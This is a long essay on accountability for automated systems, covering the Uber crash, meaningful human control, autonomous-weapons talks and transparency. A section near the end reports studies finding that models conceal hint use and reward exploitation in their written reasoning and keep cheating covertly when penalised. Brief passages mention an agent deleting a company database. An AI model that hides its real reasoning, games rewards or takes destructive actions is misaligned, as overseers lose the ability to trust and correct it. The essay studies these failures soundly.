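On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency, so she was on the loop. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's records.

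| Seconds before impact | How the system classified Herzberg | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Predicted that she was not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Predicted that she would stay still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown object, changing several times | Predicted that she would stay still or travel along the next lane |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Predicted that she would stay still, then that she would travel along the next lane |
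| 1.5 | Unknown object | Found her partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Found her fully in the car's path, too late to steer, and held off braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |

The system detected Herzberg in good time but never classified her as a pedestrian. Its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the system reclassified her, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not determine that she was walking steadily towards the car's lane.

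Uber had programmed the one-second pause to prevent hard braking after false alarms. The car did not alert Vasquez when the pause began. When it ended, the system could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements, and its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

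Vasquez was streaming a television show on her phone. She had looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving, including five of the last six seconds before the crash. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

The Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly in such a situation. It isn't, but the investigators found that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. 12News reported that Vasquez had less than a second to react, which is roughly how long she had once she looked up.

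Uber had given her a job that people do badly. Its test cars originally carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record what the system did. In the autumn of 2017 Uber gave both tasks to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. Cameras filmed the drivers, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Even so, Uber had identified 18 drivers who broke its ban on phones in the 11 months to February 2018. It dismissed nine and retrained the rest. Its head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, did the safety manager's job as well.

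The NTSB identifies causes but does not assign blame. It named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause. It found that Uber contributed by assessing risks and supervising drivers poorly, and by failing to deal with the drivers' complacency. The other contributing factors it listed were Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, possibly because drugs had impaired her judgement.

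Prosecutors treated the driver and the company differently. In March 2019 the county attorney who reviewed the case found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber as a corporation. She gave no further reasons, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019). Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023, and the court sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (Shepardson, 2023, *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty*).

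At the hearing, the prosecutor said that Vasquez "had one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. Her lawyer replied that Uber had failed to take precautions and that, with only one person in the car, an accident was bound to happen eventually, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

Both have a point. Vasquez knew the rule about phones, had driven the route 73 times and could have looked up at any moment, so she meets the ordinary conditions for blame. But Uber also knew the risk. Its own records showed that drivers used their phones, and research on automation had long shown that people are poor at watching a machine that rarely fails. Uber could have kept the second person in each car or watched its own recordings. After the crash, it put a second person back in each car, added cameras that alert drivers who look away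 for several seconds, and left Volvo's emergency braking switched on.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people misattribute responsibility for an accident to someone who had limited control over the automated system involved. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish took the term from the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the operator nearest to the accident takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the system and its designers.

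Memex's Observer column *Moral crumple zones* places Vasquez in this position, alongside the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of a crashed Air France airliner. She fits the description only partly. The car gave her no useful warning, which limited her control, but she could have prevented the death if she had been watching, so the blame she received was not misplaced. Elish's concern still has support, because no one else faced a criminal charge even though Uber's managers had made several choices that left safety dependent on one person's attention.

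A wrongful arrest in Detroit is a clearer example. Police arrested a Black man because a facial recognition system had wrongly matched him to a suspect. The companies that supplied the technology blamed the investigators, and so did the police chief, who said on television that facial recognition had not failed. Yet according to Green, the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective should have checked the match, but the department had given its officers an unreliable tool.

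Green notes that institutions can promote an algorithm's accuracy while using human oversight to deflect criticism of it. Austria's public employment service promoted an algorithm for assessing job seekers as objective and precise, but when critics objected, it described the algorithm as only a "second opinion" for staff to review. An agency that makes both claims can take credit for the system's correct decisions and blame a member of staff for its mistakes.

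A simple precaution is to decide in advance who answers for what. If Uber had written down that one person would watch the road alone for hours, and that a named manager had judged this safe, the manager would have had to explain that judgement after the crash. The manager might also have asked for evidence before signing.

### Measuring an overseer's influence

Whether an operator had limited control is partly a factual question, and Douer and Meyer try to answer it with a number. They define a person's share of causal responsibility as the part of the outcome's variation that the machine's output does not account for. For a system that classifies things and leaves the final decision to a person, their formula is:

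Share = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

Y is the machine's output and Z is the action that follows. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, so a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 and a certain event has an entropy of 0. H(Z) is the uncertainty about the action before anyone sees the machine's output, and H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The person's share is 0 if the output completely determines the action and 1 if it gives no information about the action.

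Suppose a machine recommends "pay" and "refuse" equally often, and a clerk follows each recommendation 95% of the time. Payment and refusal are then also equally likely, so H(Z) is 1. The remaining uncertainty is −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05, which is about 0.07 + 0.22, so her share is 0.29. The same calculation gives the following results for other clerks.

| How the clerk decides | Share |
|---|---|
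| Always follows the machine | 0 |
| Follows it 95% of the time | 0.29 |
| Follows it 80% of the time | 0.72 |
| Ignores it and tosses a coin | 1 |
| Always does the opposite | 0 |

The clerk who tosses a coin gets the highest possible score, although her decisions have nothing to do with whether the invoices are genuine. The clerk who reverses every recommendation scores 0, because anyone who knows the machine's output can predict what she will do. The formula therefore measures how much independent influence a person has on the outcome, not whether she uses it well.

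Douer and Meyer apply the formula to their weapon operator, assuming that she is perfectly rational and knows how accurate the machine is. Her share of responsibility depends mostly on how well she and the machine can each tell targets from other objects. If the machine is more than twice as good at this as she is, her share falls below 20%. If it is more than three times as good, her share is close to 0, because a rational person would nearly always follow it. Her share can still be larger if she and the machine's designers value the outcomes very differently, for example if she cares far more than they do about avoiding hitting civilians.

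This is a serious problem for rules that keep a person in the loop, because the operator contributes almost nothing even with full authority to overrule the machine. Douer and Meyer warn that as machines improve, organisations may keep people in place only to satisfy regulators, and then expose them to legal liability and self-blame for outcomes they barely influenced.

The formula is less useful for judging a single accident because it averages over many decisions, which is also why Douer and Meyer prefer it to the 1/(k + 1) measure for designing systems. It also measures only the influence a person had, even if she could have had more. While Vasquez was watching television, the car's software determined nearly everything it did, so her score for that part of the trip would have been close to 0. That hardly excuses her, since looking away was what she did wrong. A low score counts in an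 overseer's favour only if a careful person in the same seat would also have scored low.

A reviewer who rarely disagrees with the machine can also be doing the job well. If a machine is right 95% of the time and a clerk checks every invoice thoroughly, she will agree with it about 95% of the time. A clerk who rejects one payment in 20 at random will have about the same agreement rate. Guidance from bodies including Britain's data protection regulator warns that a decision may count as fully automated if the reviewer agrees with the machine too often. That rule would catch some rubber-stamping, but it could also penalise a careful clerk whose machine is accurate.

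A better test is to plant errors. Airports already do this with baggage screeners, by occasionally inserting an image of a weapon into the X-ray of an ordinary bag. If the company slipped 40 forged invoices into a month's work and the clerk caught 34, it would know that her approval was worth something. If she caught three, it would know she could not fairly be its main safeguard, and could find out whether she needed more time, better information or a different job.

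### Approving thousands of steps

An AI agent makes each of these difficulties worse, because it can ask for approval far more often than a person can consider the requests. Suppose the company's agent also reads email, updates the accounts and negotiates with suppliers, and takes 5,000 steps a week. At 10 seconds a step, the clerk would spend about 14 hours a week on approvals.

If one step in 1,000 is harmful, 5 of the 5,000 are. Suppose she is good at the job, catching 4 of them and wrongly stopping only 1% of the harmless steps, or about 50. Then only 4 of her roughly 54 interventions, or 7%, prevent harm. Her colleagues will mostly notice the other 50, so she will be under pressure to approve more readily, and she may give in without realizing it.

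Many people stop approving an agent's individual steps. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic reported that new users of its coding agent let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step (in the loop) to monitoring the agent and intervening (on the loop), and at least some of them were still paying attention. But the interruption rate doesn't show whether they stopped the agent at the right moments.

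Human monitoring doesn't help when harm happens as quickly as the nine-second deletion at PocketOS. Requiring human approval would have worked better there, if the agent asked for it rarely enough for someone to read each request.

The natural solution is to let the agent take reversible steps alone and require approval for the few that could do serious damage. This works only if something other than the agent decides which steps those are. PocketOS's agent might well have classified its deletion as a routine fix. A cloud host can instead require confirmation for every command that destroys live data, whatever the agent's reason for sending it. The wording of the request also matters, because "Delete volume?" is easy to approve, while "Permanently delete all customer bookings and their backups?" would make most people stop.

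If the clerk approves ten steps a week, she can answer for those ten, as long as the requests gave her the information she needed. Whoever decided that the other 4,990 needed no approval should answer for that decision, and the company should record who that was. If a supplier's money goes to a thief through a payment the clerk never saw, the company can't adequately explain the loss by saying that she was in the loop.

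This arrangement can still miss harms that come from a combination of steps. For example, on Monday the agent receives an email and asks to update a supplier's bank details. On Wednesday it asks to raise the limit on payments to that supplier, and on Friday it asks to pay a large invoice. Each request looks ordinary, and a clerk who sees them one at a time, among dozens of others, could approve all three without being careless. The designer of the approval screen could have made it show her on Friday that the bank details had changed four days earlier.

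## Meaningful human control

A person can approve or watch a machine's decisions without having the kind of control needed to hold her fairly responsible for them. In debates about autonomous weapons, campaigners and diplomats therefore began to ask for "meaningful human control", a phrase the British organisation Article 36 put forward in 2013. People with very different views of these weapons could support it, partly because nobody had defined it in detail. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to define it in a way that engineers could design for.

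### Why pressing a button may not be enough

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use a case from Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre to argue that a person can be present without being in control. In a similar case, an officer sits at the console of an air-defence system. When the system selects a target, a light comes on, and she has two seconds to press a button that fires a missile. No missile can launch without her, so she is in the loop. But she sees only the light and has no time to find out what caused it. Other people have already settled the more important questions, such as which radar signals count as hostile.

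Giving the officer more influence would not necessarily solve the problem. She might choose every target herself and still misjudge what the missile can distinguish, or she might be too tired or too trusting of the machine to react to a warning. A government could still declare her responsible, but that would be unfair and might fail in court, because criminal law usually requires knowledge, intention and a real opportunity to act differently.

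Some critics of autonomous weapons, including the philosopher Peter Asaro, insist that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. The legal scholar Mark Roorda thinks a commander can exercise enough control beforehand by following NATO's targeting procedures, which limit the weapon to situations where it will behave as the commander intends. In his view, a commander who ignores the procedures is culpable for the result.

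Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that a person can control a weapon from a distance and in advance, but they doubt that commanders know enough for the procedures to work. They cite Dan Saxon, a former prosecutor at the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal, who listed what a general would have to consider before using such a weapon. The list includes whether the weapon can comply with the law of war in that place, whether his staff could switch it off at once, and whether the enemy could take it over. Even if a procedure requires the general to consider these questions, he may not know enough to answer them.

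### From guidance control to tracking and tracing

The theory of meaningful human control builds on an account of responsibility for ordinary actions. In their 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*, the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue that people are responsible for actions over which they have "guidance control". Guidance control requires that the process leading to the action respond to reasons and be the person's own.

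A process responds to reasons if, in a wide enough range of situations, it would recognise a strong reason to act differently and change the action. An agoraphobic man may see that someone in the street needs help and know that he ought to go, but be unable to leave the house. His fear would keep him inside despite almost any reason to go out. The process is a person's own if she accepts that her decisions affect the world and that others may react to her because of them. Someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin is still responsible for the decision. A victim of brainwashing may have good reason to disown the process behind her choices.

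If a coin can be part of how a person makes a decision, so can a drone or a car. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore treat an autonomous system as part of the process through which people act, and adapt each of Fischer and Ravizza's requirements to it.

The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts on which those reasons depend. A test drawn from the philosopher Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge is to ask what the system would do if the facts were different. If children were near a target, a weapon's sensors would have to detect them, and the weapon would have to hold fire because its commander has a strong reason not to kill children. If there were no children nearby, the sensors would have to detect none.

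A good record does not prove that a system is tracking the right thing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier trained to tell wolves from huskies. It did well on new pictures, but it relied on the background, because most of the wolves stood in snow, and it would have labelled a husky in snow a wolf. A weapon that recognised enemy tanks by the weather in its training pictures could also pass its tests.

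The requirement that the process be one's own becomes the tracing condition. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be in a position to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold her responsible for those effects. This extends the idea that a drunk driver's guilt traces back to his earlier decision to drink, because it allows the earlier choice to be someone else's. For example, a pilot should check that his plane's collision-avoidance system will let him do his duty, but he has to rely on its designers and mechanics. If they fail him, responsibility may trace back to them.

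The tracing condition requires one person to have both kinds of understanding. Suppose a weapon's programmers know where it fails but assume that commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they lack training. Everyone means well, and the group has all the necessary knowledge, but nobody meets the condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that this is a responsibility gap.

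### A car that hands back control too late

Suppose a driver-assistance system steers a car along a motorway at 30 metres per second (108 km/h). According to the manual, the driver must be ready to take over at any time. At some roadworks, the lane markings end 200 metres before a concrete barrier. The software keeps estimating where the lane is until the car is 30 metres from the barrier, then sounds an alarm and hands back control, leaving the driver one second to react. If she needs five seconds to look up, understand the situation and steer, the alarm should have sounded at least 150 metres from the barrier.

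In 2022 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration examined 16 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot had hit emergency or road maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot had handed control back to the driver less than a second before impact.

The car in the example fails the tracking condition because it does not respond to the driver's reasons or anyone else's, even though she is in charge of it when it crashes. The driver, the manufacturer and the road authority all have a strong reason to want the car to slow down when it loses the lane, but it continues at the same speed. The timing of the handover depends on the software's confidence level, not on whether the driver can do anything useful.

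Whether the car also fails the tracing condition depends on its makers. If the engineers know how late the alarm will sound but think the manual makes that the driver's problem, and the driver expects a proper warning, nobody both knows about the late alarm and accepts responsibility for it. If the chief engineer knows about the late alarm and accepts that she will have to answer for it, the car meets the condition. The handover still needs to be repaired, because the car will still hit the barrier.

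The fix is to warn the driver earlier and have the car stop safely if she does not respond. Suppose the car is travelling at 30 metres per second and the alarm sounds when the markings end, 200 metres from the barrier. The car continues at that speed for two seconds, covering 60 metres, and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared. It needs another 30² / (2 × 4) = 112.5 metres to stop, which leaves about 27 metres to the barrier. The driver has more than nine seconds to take over, and the car does not crash even if she is asleep. If the sensors could detect the problem only 100 metres ahead, the same sequence would work only up to about 77 km/h, so the car would have to drive more slowly or avoid that road.

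Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also allow engineers to change the car's surroundings, for example by giving automated vehicles their own lanes. Repairing the tracing condition takes organisation and training. The manufacturer could require a named engineer to measure how long real drivers take to respond, and to approve the handover knowing that she will answer for it. Driving courses could also teach people what the system cannot do.

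### Making the conditions usable

The car was an easy case because everyone wanted the same thing. For harder cases, Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio proposed in 2020 that designers order people's reasons by how close they are to the system's action. A driver's intention to turn left now is very close to what the car does. Her plan to be at work by nine is further away, and her general wish to travel safely and society's reasons for having traffic laws are further still. Engineers usually concentrate on the closest reasons, making sure that a car obeys the wheel and the pedals. The ordering explains how a car that resists a drowsy driver's sudden jerk of the wheel can be under more meaningful control than one that obeys it, since it responds to her more distant wish to travel safely.

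Designers can order the reasons to see which ones they have neglected, but not to determine which should prevail. For example, a driver may want to drive at 140 km/h where the limit is 110. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would have the system always obey the traffic rules and sometimes follow the unwritten conventions of the road, but not one driver's own interpretation of them. This is sensible, but it follows from a view about who should set the rules for roads, not from the tracking condition.

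Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2023) proposed four properties that are closer to engineering requirements and illustrated them with automated vehicles and hiring software. The car with the late alarm lacks all four if its engineers leave responsibility to the driver.

| Property | How the car falls short |
|---|---|
| The system has explicit moral as well as technical limits on where it may operate, and stays within them | It drives on roads where it cannot warn the driver in time |
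| People and the system have compatible representations of each other and of the situation | The driver thinks the car can find the lane, and the car has no estimate of how ready she is |
| People have the ability and authority to match their responsibility | The driver is supposed to prevent a crash in one second |
| The system's actions are linked to those of people who know they are responsible | No one who accepts responsibility approved the timing of the alarm |

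A safety team could check a design against this list more easily than against the original two conditions. The team would still have to decide how much warning is enough, which requires measuring how quickly real drivers respond and judging how many slow ones to allow for.

Drone swarms test these ideas further, because each drone follows simple local rules and the operator does not steer any of them individually. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026) studies swarms that help rescuers after disasters, and argues that people must be able to understand, contest and answer for what such a system does, from design to later review. Some swarm systems are meant to take over tasks when the operator is overloaded. This may help her, but it also reduces her control when the situation is most confusing.

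Longo also warns that organisations turn principles like meaningful control into checklists and audit trails, and then into prompts that an operator has to confirm on a screen. The operator may then be in the same position as the officer with her button, keeping formal responsibility while losing any practical chance to object.

### Whose reasons, and who could have acted

The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant people's reasons, but does not specify who those people are. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this, requiring only that the reasons be human ones and expecting people to disagree about which reasons matter. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) finds that "reasons" is also ambiguous, since a person's reasons can mean the considerations that actually move her or those that ought to.

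Suppose a commander knows that a weapon cannot tell soldiers from civilians and uses it for an unlawful attack because it gives her an advantage. The weapon does what she wants but does not respond to the reason that should have stopped her. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count this as meaningful control because the commander is plainly culpable, and they add that a system can be under control and still serve bad ends. This is the right result for a court deciding whom to blame. A regulator deciding whether an army may have the weapon needs the other reading of the tracking condition, on which a weapon fails if it cannot respond to the presence of civilians. Anyone who applies the condition should therefore state which reading they mean.

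A system can also meet the tracing condition through someone who was powerless. Suppose a junior test engineer discovers the late alarm, realises that people will die and feels responsible, but has no authority to delay the car's release. The car appears to meet the condition because she understands both the system and her moral position. Yet it would be unfair to blame her for the crash if she had reported the problem and her managers had overruled her.

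Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can reply that tracing is meant to ensure that somebody is able and motivated to prevent harm, as well as to find someone to blame afterwards. But their definition mentions only what the person understands. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' third property adds the missing requirement that the person have ability and authority. Then only the manager who could have delayed the car can pass the test, provided that he listened to the engineer.

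Hindriks and Veluwenkamp deny that there are responsibility gaps, but argue that machines can leave a "control gap". Autonomous machines have causal control over what they do, and they should be built to behave as if they had guidance control, so that the risk they pose is morally acceptable. A control gap exists when a machine falls short of this standard. If the manufacturer knowingly sold the car with the late alarm, it is easy to say who is to blame, but the control gap remains until someone changes the software. A lack of control is therefore a separate problem from a lack of anyone responsible, and designers who pursue control only to have someone to blame may stop too soon.

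This objection affects the reasons for wanting meaningful human control more than the demand for it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci recommend such control as a remedy for all four responsibility gaps they identify, including the gap in active responsibility, which concerns preventing harm. Regulators may also find the concept of a control gap more useful than that of a responsibility gap, because they can test for a control gap before anyone is hurt, by running the car towards a barrier on a test track.

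The two approaches disagree about a machine that is safe but that nobody understands. If its risk is acceptable, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp would find no control gap, while Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would hold that it is not under meaningful human control. A practical argument for the stricter view is that a machine that is safe on today's roads may become dangerous when the roads change, and someone who understands why it is safe is more likely to notice in time.

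### The weapons negotiations

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. They still disagree about what control means. In September 2025 delegates were debating the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control", according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025).

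On 4 September 2026, the treaty's expert group agreed on elements for a possible agreement. These describe a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology, operating together, that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that earlier drafts covered only "functionally integrated" components, which would have excluded a weather station that sends useful but unnecessary data to a missile battery. The new wording may cover loose networks in which different sensors and programs find the target each time. Such networks are hard to reconcile with the tracing condition, because nobody may have understood a combination that formed for a single attack.

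The description depends on whether an operator intervenes, which is a poor guide to whether anyone has meaningful control. An earlier draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), made clear that a weapon can count as autonomous even if a person sets the parameters of its targets in advance. But a weapon that cannot fire until an officer presses a button seems to fall outside the description, even if the officer has two seconds to decide and no information to base the decision on.

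The group's draft report from the summer also had rules about control itself, requiring human judgement and control, testing in realistic and varied conditions, and weapons that select and attack targets predictably and reliably. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross called the testing and reliability rules essential to making control meaningful. These two rules come close to the tracking and tracing conditions, since a commander cannot understand the effects of an unpredictable weapon.

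The Red Cross also wanted to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to limit other autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. It gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and then returns to civilian use before the strike. A weapon that has identified the bus as a target may not register the change, which is a failure of tracking. A tank does not become civilian in this way, so limiting the targets makes the weapon's task easier, much as separate lanes do for a car. *Robots asesinos sin líneas rojas* (Morales, 2026) concludes that the text the group adopted defines autonomous weapons but dilutes control over them.

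The draft under discussion in March recognised that responsibility cannot be transferred to machines, a point Stop Killer Robots welcomed in *Box V* (2026). Like California's ban on blaming an AI system's autonomy, this principle removes an excuse without identifying who should be held responsible.

In October seven countries proposed 25 days of negotiations on AI weapons and a draft treaty in 2027. The Peruvian diplomat Elmer Schialer then suggested 30 days over two years, with a draft by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, also reports that 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject on 29 October. But members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) decide by consensus, so a single country can block a proposal that nearly all the others support.

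At talks in Geneva that ended on November 21, the members agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), but they did not commit to binding rules. About 100 countries had wanted such rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, as Farge (2026) reports in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*. Some observers and former military officials now suggest preparing for negotiations outside the treaty. Willing countries could agree on stricter rules there, but those rules would not bind the major military powers that stayed out.

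Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping also discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen that month. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China's account called for keeping AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. Even if both countries put it in writing, it would require less than meaningful control, because the officer who presses her button when the light comes on would count as involved.

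## What transparency can and cannot do for accountability

Laws and guidelines often respond to the responsibility gap by demanding transparency. The word can mean at least four different things, and an organisation can provide one while withholding the others.

The hospital whose AI system missed the woman's tumour could be transparent in several ways. It could tell patients that software reads their scans, or publish how the developer built and tested the software. It could try to explain why the software cleared her scan. It could also keep a record of which version read the scan, when, and what it reported.

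| Kind of transparency | Question it helps answer | Who usually asks |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosing that AI is in use | Was a machine involved? | The person dealing with it |
| Documenting how developers built and tested it | Was it reasonable to release it and use it? | Regulators, buyers and courts |
| Explaining a single decision | Why did I get this result? | The person affected, or a professional who relies on the system |
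| Recording what the system did | What happened, in what order and on whose instructions? | Investigators, insurers and courts |

Documentation is most directly relevant to blame, because it shows what people knew when they chose to use the system. The hospital's best defence is its trial on 20,000 past scans, and a judge can read the results without understanding the network. Disclosure achieves little by itself, but a patient who doesn't know that software analysed her scan will not think to ask about it.

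### When an explanation is unnecessary or not enough

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that making algorithms explainable is neither necessary nor sufficient to close responsibility gaps. By "explainable" they mean that a user can study how the system turns inputs into outputs.

Suppose a welfare office buys software to detect fraud. The supplier warns that nobody can explain its individual results, and a trial shows that it wrongly flags 1 honest claimant in 20. The director lets it stop payments automatically anyway. If the office has 40,000 honest claimants, she should expect it to cut off about 2,000 of them. She is to blame for that, and an investigator can show that without explaining any individual result. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci make the same point about commanders and car makers who knowingly deploy unpredictable machines.

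But one of those 2,000 people may ask why she has lost her rent money, and the office can tell her only that the software flagged her. If it confused her with someone else, she could easily prove the mistake once she knew. The office therefore needs an explanation to answer her properly, even though the director can be blamed without one.

Now suppose the software is a single line of arithmetic. It divides a claimant's yearly income by 26 and treats the result as her income for each fortnight. A woman who earned $26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second appears to have earned $1,000 a fortnight throughout, so the office accuses her of claiming benefits dishonestly while she was out of work. Every caseworker can see the mistake, but none may override the formula's result. The contractor can change the formula only when the ministry's contract manager orders it, and the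 manager can do that only after an annual review.

Everyone understands how this system works, yet it keeps stopping payments. Caseworkers who reported the problem are not to blame, but whoever signed a contract that gave nobody the power to suspend the software probably is, so this may not be a true gap in culpability. It is a failure of active responsibility, and explaining the formula would not fix it. Australia's Robodebt scheme used similar averaging, which was never hard to follow, to demand repayments from hundreds of thousands of people. In 2023 a royal commission criticised ministers and senior officials over the scheme.

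Explanations can also come too late. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci note that people may be able to understand a complex system only after the fact, and that even then it may take a few specialists a long time. American investigators reconstructed how Uber's car had classified Elaine Herzberg in each of the last seconds before it hit her. This helped show what Uber had done wrong, but the explanation wasn't available to anyone in the car at the time.

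### Whether a model's stated reasons are its real ones

Language models can explain their own answers, and many write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers call such an explanation faithful if it describes what actually produced the answer, which a fluent explanation may not do.

Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the change, so the researchers checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. When the hint presented the answer as information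 from unauthorised access to a computer system, Claude's reasoning mentioned it 41% of the time and R1's 19%.

Anthropic's researchers also trained models on tasks with a flaw that rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99% of cases, but in most tasks their reasoning mentioned it less than 2% of the time. Some wrote elaborate justifications for the wrong answer instead.

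In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Iván Arcuschin and colleagues looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting hints. They asked models pairs of questions, such as whether river A is longer than river B and whether river B is longer than river A. A model that answers yes to both has contradicted itself. If it does this systematically and gives plausible reasons each time, those reasons probably did not drive its answers. GPT-4o mini showed this pattern at a rate of 13%, compared with 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length.

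These figures differ partly because they count different cases. Anthropic's percentages include only cases in which a hint changed the model's answer, while Arcuschin's include all pairs of questions, most of which gave the model no reason to go wrong. A model's explanations may therefore be accurate on ordinary questions but much less accurate when something improper has influenced it, which is when an investigator most needs them. All these models are now old, so the exact rates may not hold for current ones.

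Written reasoning is more reliable when a model cannot do the task without it. In August 2025 the evaluator METR repeated the hint experiment with clues that took several steps to decode, and the models' reasoning almost always showed that they had used them. This is encouraging for long tasks by AI agents, where a plan may be too complicated to carry out without writing it down. But developers can make written reasoning less reliable. OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that when they penalised a model for writing about its intention to cheat, it continued to cheat without writing about it.

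An explanation a model writes afterwards is weaker evidence still. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One group of features inside the network estimated the sum while another computed its last digit. But when asked how it got 95, the model described the standard school method of adding the digits and carrying the one.

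The confession that PocketOS's agent wrote after deleting the database deserves the same caution. The agent may have guessed, as it wrote, but the founder could learn this more reliably from the commands it had sent. An investigator can treat a model's explanation as a lead and test it. If a lending model attributes a refusal to low income, she can raise the income in the application, keep everything else the same and run the model again. If the model still refuses the loan, low income was not the deciding factor.

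The people who deploy a system cannot meet their own duty to explain by passing on the system's account of its own decisions. A bank manager who does that has only given reasons the model generated, which may not be the real ones, and still has to say why the bank trusted the model.

### A court that could not see the system

Official secrecy can make even a simple system impossible to examine, as a Dutch case about welfare fraud shows.

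The Dutch government's SyRI system combined personal records from different public bodies in 17 categories, including work, taxes, housing, debts and benefits. A risk model then flagged people for possible investigation. The government used SyRI only in what it called problem districts. It kept the risk model and its indicators secret, arguing that fraudsters would otherwise learn how to avoid detection.

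Civil rights groups, a trade union and two writers sued. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but found the legislation too opaque and too hard to verify to justify such a serious intrusion. The state did not appeal.

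The claimants suspected that SyRI used deep learning, while the state described it as a simple decision tree. The court said that it could not tell who was right, because the state had not provided information that anyone could check. It also could not assess whether the model discriminated against poorer people or migrants. The law also did not require officials to tell people that SyRI had flagged them, so those people had no good way to defend themselves.

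The ruling was about privacy, but it also exposed a failure of public accountability in Bovens's sense, because secrecy prevented the court from judging the state's answer. If the state was telling the truth, the system was simple enough for any judge to understand. The state's worry about fraudsters was reasonable, but it could have let an independent body inspect the model in confidence.

### What European law requires

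The EU's AI Act contains duties for each kind of transparency. Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to design systems so that people know when they are interacting with AI, according to the European Commission. The duties that matter more for accountability apply mainly to high-risk systems.

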